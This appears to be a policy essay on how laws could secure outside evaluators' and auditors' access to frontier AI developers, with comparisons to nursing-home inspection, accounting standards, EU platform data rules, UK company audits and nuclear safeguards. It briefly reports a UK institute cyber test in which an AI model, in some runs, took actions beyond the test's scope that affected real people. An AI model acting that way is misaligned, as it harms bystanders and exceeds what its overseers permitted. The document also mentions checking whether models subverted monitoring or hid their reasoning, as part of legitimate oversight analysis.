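Google and Meta were among the four companies that took part in METR's pilot in early 2026, but xAI was not. The participants had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. However, each company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

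METR also acknowledges that it had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and didn't consider central, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These choices are understandable for a nonprofit that needs companies to keep cooperating, but they mean that the best source covering several developers gives little evidence about which was most open.

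Government institutes sometimes get versions of a model that the public can't use. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

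In an access dispute, an evaluator could cite this case as evidence that a developer has already given an outsider a model without those safeguards, and that the test revealed behaviour worth knowing about. A developer could cite it as evidence that such tests can harm bystanders. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, which suggests that safer testing conditions can remove at least some of the danger.

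Developers can also cite evaluators' own security as a reason to limit access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Incidents like these are a reason to have evaluators work on the developer's premises, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, but they hardly justify refusing access.

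### Standards written by evaluators

Evaluators have started to write down what they need. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations and calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI. But "sufficient" is not much clearer than "reasonably necessary", so a developer and an evaluator who disagreed about access to raw reasoning traces under the Illinois Act would probably still disagree under AEF-1.

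Under Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer instead makes specific safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them. This makes it clearer what access is "necessary". For example, to check the claim "our models have not tried to subvert monitoring during internal use", an evaluator needs the internal transcripts and the monitoring records. The approach works less well if developers can choose claims that are easy to check.

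In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for verification. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, argues that developers' claims are mostly too vague to confirm or disprove. There is no shared understanding of what companies do to control their models, or how well it works. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly because competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents. If so, heavy redaction also slows the spread of good practice between companies.

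### Whose practice would count?

Companies' habits can become the accepted meaning of a vague law, but it is unclear which companies' habits would count. Of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, four had given METR raw reasoning traces from an internal model at least once by March 2026, but only Anthropic has clearly granted employee-like access. If a court treated these five companies as the whole industry and followed the median, it would find that sharing traces was normal but employee-like access was not.

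The median is also slow to change. Anthropic could open all its records without changing it, but two of the four companies would have to stop sharing traces before most of the industry withheld them. A developer would have some reason to object that a single one-month pilot isn't a custom, especially when any participant could quietly leave.

If the most open developer set the legal standard, evaluators could demand the access METR has at Anthropic. A court is unlikely to adopt that standard, because it would require every company to copy whatever the most generous one tried. Anthropic's example is still good evidence that such access is practical, just as one tug line's use of radios was evidence in *The T.J. Hooper* that tugs could carry them. Other developers could reply that Anthropic chose six people from an organisation it already knew, which is weak evidence that it would be practical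 to open the same tools to any auditor with a contract.

The access a company has given in the past is most useful as evidence against claims that access is too dangerous or too expensive. A developer that gave METR raw traces in 2026 would struggle to argue in 2028 that no outsider can safely see them, though it could still argue that a particular auditor has worse security than METR. But past access would be a poor way to define how much access a company must give. Anthropic would have to give far more than a rival that had never given any, and developers would have another reason to withhold access.

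The EU's code of practice seems to allow more than one reading of "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues say can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". In January they thought best practice was black-box access with minimal information, but they expected this to change. The pilot with four companies and the embedded arrangements came later, so a regulator that still relied on the January reading would ask for less than several companies have since provided.

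In Illinois, the argument may be about which outside evaluators an auditor should be compared with. The Act's "best practices" are those of auditors, and METR doesn't do compliance audits. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including Accenture, less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. A developer could say that a consulting firm hired to check compliance should get Accenture's terms. The auditor could answer that someone who must explain why a company departed from its own framework needs at least as many internal records as someone who studies risk.

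The developer would also have better evidence. It knows its own confidential contracts and could produce the restrictive ones to show that narrow access is normal. The auditor would have to rely on the few terms that companies and evaluators have published.

A court would most likely start from median industry practice, using Anthropic's arrangement to show what is feasible and the developer's own record to answer exaggerated objections. The European Commission, which isn't tied to industry custom, could start from the most open firm and ask the others why they can't do the same.

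### Access that companies can withdraw

This access depends on companies continuing to cooperate. Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and doubts that it would meet the independence rules for financial auditors. The point about revocation is hard to dispute. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

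If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could say so publicly, and many people would assume the worst. OpenAI wouldn't have to end anything, because its pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce expire by themselves. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. By the time the first Illinois audits begin in 2028, normal practice could be much more open than it is now, or OpenAI could be back to offering brief tests before release.

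A legislature worried about this could base the duty on access already given, for example by requiring each developer to give auditors at least the access it gave any outside evaluator in 2026. Companies then couldn't lower the baseline by withdrawing access, but those that had been most open would still have to provide the most.

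## Where do fixed lists fail, and where do they work?

A legislature could list what evaluators must get, so that access doesn't depend on what companies volunteer. But a precise list might not make the law more certain. Some of the best evidence comes from nursing homes, where inspectors applying vague standards seem to have agreed with each other more than inspectors checking precise rules. Hardly anyone has tested the usual assumption that officials agree more often when a rule is precise.

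### Nursing homes

In 1987 Australia began inspecting nursing homes against 31 broad standards, which required, for example, that staff respect residents' dignity and that the home have a "homelike environment". The United States had more than 500 federal rules by 1986, and with state rules included, most American inspectors had over a thousand to check. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared how consistently inspectors applied the two systems. They had expected the Australian standards to do badly.

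In the Australian test, an experienced nurse visited each of about 50 homes at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team separately rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The homes' total scores had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 means perfect consistency. This rose to 0.96 after the two sides compared notes. Even on the "homelike environment" standard, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes before conferring.

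American inspectors did much worse in three earlier studies. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams inspected the same 20 homes about a month apart and cited 437 violations, but they agreed on only 8% of them. In Tennessee, a second team arrived a day after the first and cited only 25% of the rules the first had cited. The best result came from 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, where two teams visited at the same time and agreed on 58% of the violations.

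The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because they measure different things. Total scores can match even if two raters fault a home on different standards, whereas the American percentages count only violations that both teams found. For a rough conversion, suppose the nurse and the team each marked 13 of the 31 standards as unmet, which was the average in the Australian test. Suppose also that they agreed on 27 of the 31, or 87%, which is close to their agreement on "homelike environment". Of the 15 standards that at least one of them marked as unmet, both would have marked 11, or 73%. That is still higher than 58%, but the difference is much smaller than the one between 93 and 8.

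Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that all the studies had small samples and design flaws, and that they could be wrong about which system was more consistent. But they had also watched 103 inspections in the two countries, and their observations make the result more plausible. Nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind. One American inspector said that he and his colleagues used about 10% of the state rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. Teams tended to decide first that something was wrong and then look for a rule to cite, so the same fault might count as one violation or three depending on how hard they looked. The long list gave inspectors more discretion, because they could choose which rules to enforce.

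Precise instructions also caused arguments. While choosing which residents to examine, four nurses spent 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as "physical therapy", and then had to call their supervisor. The Australian teams had so few standards that they could discuss the evidence on each one, and they then had to explain each rating to the home's managers.

This is stronger evidence against long lists than against precise ones. A law that named six artifacts would be much shorter than even the Australian standards, but it might grow. American industry groups complained that broad rules were unfair, and consumer groups complained that they were unenforceable, so officials kept splitting each rule into narrower ones. AI developers and evaluators could easily lengthen a list of artifacts in the same way, with developers asking for exceptions and evaluators asking for additions.

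The Australian standards also worked under conditions that an Illinois auditor won't have. Government inspectors decided what the words meant, and 93% of the homes' nursing directors had taken a course on the standards. In Illinois the developer interprets the words first, and nobody has yet trained developers and auditors together. Braithwaite and Braithwaite themselves warn that without a community that can agree on their meaning through discussion, reliance on standards leads to "unchecked domination".

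Inspectors can also agree with each other and still be wrong. American inspectors had to check systematically for mistakes in giving out medicines, and often found error rates of 10% or more. Experienced Australian inspectors, who followed their own judgement instead of a compulsory check, consistently missed this serious problem.

### Accounting standards

A company that leases a machine for most of its useful life has more or less bought it on credit, and accounting standards are meant to make the company report the debt. A precise standard might apply to leases that cover at least 75% of the machine's life, and a looser one to leases that cover "the major part" of it. Under the precise standard, a manager who wants to hide the debt can sign a lease that covers 74% of the machine's life.

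Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments with chief financial officers to test whether the wording matters. Those who applied the less precise standard agreed with each other more and were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that flattered the company. *How principles based accounting standards impact litigation* (2017), by the consulting firm Brattle, says the sample was nearly 100 US-based executives, who judged hypothetical leases, and suggests fear of lawsuits as a possible reason for their restraint. An executive who stayed below 75% can cite that figure in defence, but one who must argue about "the major part" may worry about what a court will think.

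Other researchers found conditions in which the precise standard worked better. *Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting* describes an experiment in which 135 people who prepare company accounts, more than half of them chief financial officers, classified a lease. The four groups differed in whether the standard was precise or loose and whether incentives rewarded short-term or long-term results. With long-term incentives, participants inflated income less under the precise standard than under the loose one. Agoglia and colleagues also found that executives who applied the precise standard reported less aggressively when the company had a strong audit committee, the part of a board that oversees its accounts.

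The wording of accounting standards may matter less in real accounts than in experiments. *The standard-setters' toolkit* examined retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US over a period when Australia and the UK switched to international standards. Neither telling companies to apply a principle nor leaving out numerical tests made them materially more likely to report leases as debt-financed purchases.

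The accounting studies therefore give only modest support to open standards. If executives were careful under the loose standard because they feared a lawsuit, the result might also hold under section 5(e) of the FRONTIER Act, which imposes fines for refusing access, but probably not in Illinois.

### A line that fell behind the technology

Lists go stale, and the best current example is the computing threshold for frontier models. Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). California's count includes later stages of training, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its first stage and 3 × 10^25 in later ones would total 1.1 × 10^26 and exceed California's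 threshold.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained below the 10^26-operation threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that the figure already includes the later stages of training, so those stages don't put the models over the threshold.

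Anthropic may still be covered by these laws. According to the National Law Review, a company counts as a frontier developer in California if it has trained, or even started to train, one model above the threshold. Kaplan said "most," and forum user Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that this is consistent with the larger Claude models, Fable and Mythos, having exceeded the threshold. If either did, Anthropic is a frontier developer. It also easily passes the revenue test.

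Anthropic would then still have the duties that apply to a developer, such as the yearly audit in Illinois. But duties that apply to each frontier model, such as California's requirement to publish a transparency report at release, would not cover its smaller models. A company that trained all its models below the line would escape both kinds of duty, however capable the models were. For example, a competitor that learned to train as efficiently as Anthropic could build a very capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations without having to hire an auditor.

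The threshold determines which models and companies a law covers. It doesn't directly determine what an auditor may see, but a developer could use it in an argument about access. If an auditor at a covered company asks for incident logs from a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the developer might reply that the audit concerns its duties for frontier models, that this model isn't one, and that the logs are therefore not "reasonably necessary". A list that named the logs of every model the company releases or uses internally would prevent this argument.

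In October 2025, Orrick's lawyers had expected the line to fail in the other direction. They thought cheaper computing and growing investment would push more models over it, so the law might come to cover too many developers. That could still happen. Lawmakers who choose a number now can't be sure whether it will be too high or too low in two years, so they can't just add a safety margin. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says more generally that because AI changes so quickly, acting too early risks "entrenching ineffective policies", but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm.

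California at least requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. But the department can only recommend changes, so the old number stays in force until the legislature acts.

A different metric might not stay useful for much longer. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers pace their work by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A threshold based on loss would cover a model that became powerful through efficient training. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ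 greatly in what they can do.

Lists of artifacts become outdated in the same way. "Reasoning traces" is a useful item in 2026, but if a developer switched to models that did most of their reasoning in internal signals, the item would stay on the list even though evaluators would learn less from the traces.

### Useless deliveries and missing items

A developer can provide every item on a list and still give an evaluator nothing useful. It could supply the weights without the software needed to run them, or print a million pages of reasoning traces so that nobody can search them. It could hand over an incident log with the model names and dates removed.

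Managers of American nursing homes told Braithwaite and Braithwaite how they built up a paper trail to match whatever the inspectors checked. One called it "paper compliance without real compliance". If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff would wheel in residents who were asleep, which raised the count but made the activities worse for everyone else.

A drafter can respond by specifying the form as well as the item, such as searchable, dated files delivered within five days with the software needed to read them. This is worth doing to prevent obvious tricks. But each specification gives the developer something new to interpret, and the American nursing-home rules became so long partly through repairs of this kind. Stating the purpose once is probably better, for example by requiring "a form in which the evaluator can search, run and test the material", even though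 that brings back some vagueness.

A list can also be read as excluding anything it leaves out. Lawyers know this as *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, meaning that to mention one thing is to exclude others. If a law names weights, reasoning traces and incident logs, a developer's lawyer can argue that the legislature considered what evaluators need and chose to leave out internal messages. Braithwaite and Braithwaite quote the American judge Richard Posner's warning that precise rules may "permit by implication conduct that the rule was intended to forbid".

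Missing items are a particular problem when the examiner is looking for something the other side wants to hide, as nuclear inspectors found when they could visit only the sites a country had declared. Missing items also caused trouble in New York, where the state's detailed procedures for checking nursing homes required inspectors to judge from a resident's chart whether a bedsore was improving. One inspector watched staff caring for the resident and found that the care was poor and the sore was getting worse. When the state evaluated the procedures, it recorded this as a mistake by the inspector, who had done more than the instructions required. An AI auditor with a right to see only the incident log would be in much the same position, able to read what staff had written about an incident but not to look at what the model had done.

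A law can avoid this implication by stating that its list is not complete, or by giving only examples, as the EU regulation does.

### Weights, source code and security

Developers have a serious security objection to any list that names weights or source code, because it may entitle evaluators to copies they don't need. If five evaluators each held a copy and each had a 1% chance per year of losing it to a thief, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be almost 5%. The 1% is invented, but a developer would be unlikely to accept even that risk for its most valuable asset. A theft also can't be undone, because the thief can make unlimited copies.

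Source code raises concerns about trade secrets as well as theft. It may contain training methods that a competitor would pay a lot for, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that such methods have become more important. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes gains in its models' abilities to algorithmic progress as well as reinforcement learning. If better methods let a company train a leading model with less computing power, an outsider who learns them could help a rival do the same.

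Evaluators can address much of the security concern by working on the developer's premises or servers, with the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe. A drafter could therefore list what the evaluator may do instead of what the developer must hand over. The rule "the evaluator may run, inspect and fine-tune the model on hardware that the developer controls" is as definite as "the developer must deliver the model weights" and avoids most of the security objection.

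On-site access protects weights better than ideas. Nobody can memorise billions of numbers, but an engineer can read a training method and remember it. Confidentiality duties and limits on moving to a competitor help, though both are hard to enforce once someone remembers the method. It therefore seems sensible to put access to a running model on the fixed list and be more selective with the code that trained it. An evaluator testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack rarely needs the developer's latest training method. One checking whether the developer rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning may need at least part of the training code, and should be able to ask for that part.

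When evaluators work on the developer's machines, the developer can also watch the tests or slow them down, so a law that requires on-site access needs conditions on performance and logging like those the European Commission can set. These conditions are much easier to write than a rule about which evaluators can be trusted with a copy of the model.

### What lists do well

The main advantage of a list is speed. A developer that knows it must supply its incident log on the first day of an audit can have the log ready, or write software that updates it automatically. Under an open clause, the developer may not start preparing the log until the auditor has asked for it, the lawyers have considered the request and both sides have agreed on the wording. An evaluator testing a model shortly before release may not have time to wait.

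A fixed list also means auditors don't have to bargain for access. METR can ask an AI company for a lot because the company values its approval, but a small auditing firm that hopes for another contract next year may not dare to. If the law names the log, the small firm gets it without having to ask and risk seeming difficult. Routinely receiving all the records also lets an auditor keep its suspicions private, because an auditor who requested one week of records from one monitoring system would reveal where it thinks something went wrong.

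Breaches of a list are also easy to prove. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, modelled a regulator choosing between a single benchmark for all companies and benchmarks that depend on judgement and context. The context-dependent benchmarks give investors more relevant information but are harder to enforce. The same probably applies to access, since an official can see that a listed log is missing without judging whether the auditor needed it.

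California's criteria for revising its compute threshold describe these strengths fairly well. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether people can tell in advance if the law covers them, how complicated the question is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. The 10^26 threshold does well on the first two criteria and less well on the third, since outsiders mostly had to guess how much computing power Anthropic used until Kaplan told them.

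A file with a due date does better on all three. Suppose the law requires the March incident log by 5 April. The developer knows this in January, the auditor knows on 6 April whether the log has arrived, and an official with no technical training can confirm it with one phone call. The official would still need help to tell whether the log was complete, so the list should also include something to check it against, such as the automatic records staff used to compile it.

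## What happened when other laws gave researchers, auditors and inspectors a right of access?

Access rights in other fields seldom consist of lists of specific items, such as logs, whose delivery an official can easily check. Researchers who study online platforms have a right of access in the EU, as do company auditors in the UK and inspectors at nuclear sites around the world. All of these rights led to changes in the law or arguments about its meaning. Their history gives some indication of whether better wording would get an AI evaluator more access, or whether it matters more who interprets the wording and what happens when someone refuses access.

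### Platform data in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services and puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12), as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, requires platforms to give qualifying researchers access "without undue delay" to data that is "publicly accessible in their online interface", such as public posts. Platforms must provide this access in real time where technically possible. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must also explain why the access is necessary and proportionate to their research, which must concern "systemic risks" such as threats to elections.

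The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible". An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the ordinary meaning is simple enough and covers whatever a platform publicly displays. It suggests that the DSA's inconsistent wording may come from hasty drafting, since negotiators added the relevant paragraph late, in talks between the EU's lawmaking bodies without public input. A platform could still find reasons to dispute a researcher's request for the view counts of election videos, comments that appear only after a free login, or deleted posts, even though ordinary users could see all of these at some point.

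The vague wording might have mattered less if a neutral party had received the applications. But researchers apply for public data directly to the platform, as the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The company that a researcher wants to study is therefore the first to decide whether the researcher qualifies and how much data the project needs. A researcher can complain about a refusal, but if the project concerns an election, the vote may be over before anyone rules on the complaint.

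Democracy Reporting International's *Access Granted* argues that the DSA has in many cases made access worse, because platforms responded with more restrictive rules. The organisation does this kind of research itself, so it has an interest in the question. The law also can't explain all of the decline, since X, then called Twitter, ended free access to its data interface in early 2023, months before its duties under the DSA began. Still, a legal right to public data evidently didn't stop platforms from making that data harder to get.

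The European Commission, which enforces these duties on the largest platforms, first asked 17 of them how they were complying with Article 40(12), according to a policy brief from the German think tank SNV and two research institutions. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings against two companies (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It objected mostly to procedure, saying that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have made researchers use burdensome forms and tools that often produced partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Meta denied any breach, as RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules* reported. Preliminary findings are formal accusations that a company can answer, so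 they don't settle what the law requires.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in what Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes as the first decision of its kind under the DSA. The fine covered X's obstruction of researchers, but also its misleading blue checkmarks and inadequate archive of advertisements, so it doesn't show how large a fine for blocking researchers alone would be. X's terms had forbidden researchers to collect public data independently, for example by scraping (using software to copy it from web pages). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X's own application process was also full of obstacles, and that X had 90 working days to put this right.

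Those 90 days to comply ran into April 2026. X had been subject to the strictest part of the DSA since its designation as a very large platform in April 2023, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025). An AI developer would have replaced its leading model several times in those three years.

The decision did make the law clearer. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the text, presenting it as evidence of censorship. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision shows how the Commission interprets Article 40 and limits how platforms can restrict researchers. Other platforms and their lawyers can now read that interpretation, which is how a standard is supposed to become more definite. But that clarification required the Commission's first full case, and the wording of Article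 40(12) stayed the same.

Researchers who want data that the public can't see, such as how a platform's recommendation system ranks posts, must instead apply to a national regulator. The regulator checks their credentials and project, then sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, and it must suggest an alternative. The regulator then decides.

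This procedure could not start until the Commission adopted detailed rules, which it did in July 2025 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2025). *Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025) called the rules the last missing piece. Applications opened at the end of October, almost three years after the DSA entered into force.

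The new rules also require each platform to publish a catalogue of its data. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* compares the catalogue to a restaurant menu, because without it researchers have to request data without knowing what the platform holds. AI auditors have the same difficulty under an open clause, because they can't argue that the records of an internal monitoring system are "reasonably necessary" if they don't know the system exists.

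In 2026 researchers therefore had a right to public data and a newer right to internal data. The Commission had interpreted and begun to enforce the first, and regulators administered the second. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) found that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered research. But the paper appeared only weeks after researchers could first apply for internal data, which was too early to judge how well that procedure works.

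Platforms have better reasons than AI developers to screen applicants. Any number of researchers may apply for a platform's data, much of which concerns private individuals, whereas an AI developer usually deals with one auditor it has chosen. But platform researchers have one advantage over that auditor, because the platform doesn't pay them.

### Company auditors in the United Kingdom

Section 499 of the *Companies Act 2006* gives every auditor of a British company the right to see its "books, accounts and vouchers" at all times, in whatever form the company keeps them. (Vouchers are the documents behind individual transactions, such as invoices and receipts.) The auditor may also question people connected with the company and demand whatever information "he thinks necessary" for the audit.

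Because section 499 says "he thinks", the auditor's own view of what is necessary normally settles a dispute over access. Suppose an auditor asks for emails about a disputed contract and the finance director replies that the signed contract is enough. Under a clause like the one in Illinois, the director can argue that the emails aren't "reasonably necessary", and the answer depends on whether an outsider would think the audit needed them. Under section 499, the director would have to argue that the auditor doesn't honestly think the emails are necessary, or that they have nothing to do with an audit. Both arguments are awkward to make to someone who is about to report on the company's accounts.

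Nobody has to give the auditor material covered by legal professional privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. Prosecutors also can't use people's answers to the auditor against them, except in a prosecution under section 501 for misleading or obstructing the auditor. Without this protection, an employee who had taken part in a fraud would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Parliament has widened the group of people who must answer auditors' questions. The law used to entitle auditors to information only from a company's directors and other officers. In 2004, after the collapse of the American energy company Enron, Parliament rewrote the right in *Auditors, accounts, directors' liabilities and investigations*, part of a new companies act. It added employees, subsidiaries, and anyone holding the company's books. The present law also covers people who held these positions at the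 relevant time but have since left. An auditor can therefore question the clerk who recorded a payment, who may know more about it than any director. The 2004 reforms also required directors to state that they know of no relevant information that the auditor is unaware of. This partly solves the problem of auditors not knowing what to ask for, because directors must consider what the auditor hasn't requested.

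Section 501 sets a much heavier criminal penalty for giving an auditor false information than for failing to answer. Someone who knowingly or recklessly gives materially false information can go to prison for up to two years. Someone who fails to answer without delay faces a maximum fine of £1,000 in England and Wales, and has a defence if answering wasn't reasonably practicable. That fine would matter little to a large company, though a criminal conviction might worry the individual employee.

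The auditor can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply. According to the explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, the auditor must also disclose in the audit report any failure to get all the necessary information. Banks and shareholders read that report, so for most companies this disclosure is probably a bigger threat than the fine.

It's hard to know how well these rights work, because a refusal that ends after one phone call leaves no public record. Failed audits are better documented, and two of the best known suggest that access was only part of the problem. The construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, and the UK's audit regulator later fined KPMG £21 million, largely because its auditors had not challenged what Carillion's managers told them. PwC's auditors did meet resistance at the investment firm London Capital & Finance, where a senior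 person behaved aggressively towards them and the firm gave them misleading information despite the threat of prison. PwC came to suspect fraud but eventually signed off the accounts. In 2024 the financial regulator fined PwC £15 million for failing to report its suspicions.

Both examples come from scandals, so they are weak evidence about the thousands of audits in which the right of access may have worked without attracting attention. But they show that a strong right of access is of little use to an auditor who doesn't ask hard questions or act on the answers.

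Financial auditors can also check a company's records against those held by others. If a company hides an invoice, the customer may still have a copy, and the bank has a record of the payment. An AI developer's incident log may have no counterpart outside the company, so an auditor would find it harder to notice a gap. Stolen model weights could also be more dangerous than a leaked ledger, so a legislature might reasonably let an AI auditor decide which minutes and logs it needs but hesitate to give it the same power over weights.

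### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use civilian nuclear material to make them. Its founding Statute (English text in the East German law gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974) provides for inspectors to have "access at all times to all places and data" as far as their job requires. But governments accepted much narrower access when they negotiated a model agreement for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

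That model agreement, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, dates from the early 1970s. It gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to apply its checks, known as safeguards, to all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. But on routine inspections, inspectors may go "only to the strategic points" that the country and the IAEA have agreed on, and may examine the related records. A strategic point might be where an operator weighs fuel entering a plant. A country can also reject individual inspectors and usually gets between a day and a week of notice.

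These limits kept costs down and protected commercial secrets, and they worked well for declared material. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that no country significantly diverted nuclear material under such an agreement. The problem was undeclared material. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting. The programme came to light only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council made it accept much more intrusive inspections.

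Rosenthal and colleagues blame both the model agreement's narrow wording and the way the IAEA used it. The agreement also let the IAEA request a special inspection, with access to other places, if it thought its information was inadequate. But the IAEA had to consult the country first and normally needed its consent. Diplomats came to regard special inspections as confrontational, and the IAEA's Director General was expected to have a compelling case before requesting one. Inspectors could hardly build such a case while they were confined to the strategic points. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the IAEA also seldom used its right to recheck a plant's design.

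In 1992 the IAEA reaffirmed, without new legal powers, that its existing agreements had always covered undeclared material. This dispelled some misunderstandings, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*. For two decades, habit had made the agreements seem narrower than they were. Something similar could happen to a "reasonably necessary" access standard if the first few AI auditors ask only for documents.

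In 1992, the IAEA also began requiring countries to submit the design of a new plant when they decided to build it. Under the standard arrangements, the deadline had been 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a country could build almost the entire plant in secret without breaking the agreement. An access duty that starts when an AI model goes on sale leaves a similar gap, because the developer can use the model internally before the duty applies.

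Iraq also showed that broad wording can achieve little against determined resistance. Before inspectors arrived in 1991, Iraq began dismantling its nuclear equipment and moved some of it elsewhere, according to a statement in the UN Security Council's *S/PV.2995*. Soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks removing equipment. The Council then demanded immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access, about as broad as an access clause can be. Eleven years later, the UN Security Council (2002) was still deploring Iraq's repeated obstruction. The inspectors nevertheless uncovered much of the programme, partly because other governments used aerial and satellite images to tell them where to look.

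In 1993, the IAEA used information from outside sources to justify a special inspection in North Korea, the strongest power it had under the agreement. North Korea refused access and announced that it would leave the treaty.

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can choose to adopt. Those that do must declare all parts of their nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste, and give inspectors broader access, according to an IAEA summary. Inspectors can enter every building on a nuclear site, and can seek access elsewhere if they have a question or find an inconsistency in what the country has declared. They can also take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work.

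Rosenthal and colleagues consider this a significant improvement, and the IAEA probably could not have obtained routine access to whole sites without new text. But agreement came six years after the discovery in Iraq, and negotiators narrowed the lists of equipment that countries had to report. The lists omit dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. By March 2009, six treaty members with more than one nuclear facility, including Iran and Brazil, still had not adopted the protocol.

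An AI developer has less freedom to refuse access than a sovereign state, which can leave a treaty or decline to adopt a law. But nuclear inspectors had an easier job in one way, because a secret enrichment plant needs a building, imported equipment and a lot of electricity, all of which outsiders may notice. A developer that quietly trains a new version of an existing model may leave no evidence outside its own servers, so an AI auditor who can check only what the company declares could depend even more on its honesty than those inspectors did.

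### Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing full-time inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978. One sentence in section 50.70 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires a plant to give these inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and complied with the plant's security and radiation rules.

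The NRC gave inspectors the same access as regular employees after industry commenters on its first draft recommended it. Davis (1979), in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70*, summarises 26 comments on the draft, eight of which raised concerns about access. Another commenter wanted to limit inspectors' access to proprietary information. The NRC refused because federal employees already had a legal duty to keep such information confidential and the agency checked inspection reports before publishing them.

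More companies objected to the size of the inspectors' office. The draft rule set a minimum of 250 square feet, which 16 commenters thought excessive or arbitrary. One said its professional engineers got 150. The final rule calls for space broadly in line with other offices at the site and gives 250 square feet as a guide. The NRC settled both arguments by comparing inspectors with the plant's own staff, so it didn't have to find one number that suited every plant.

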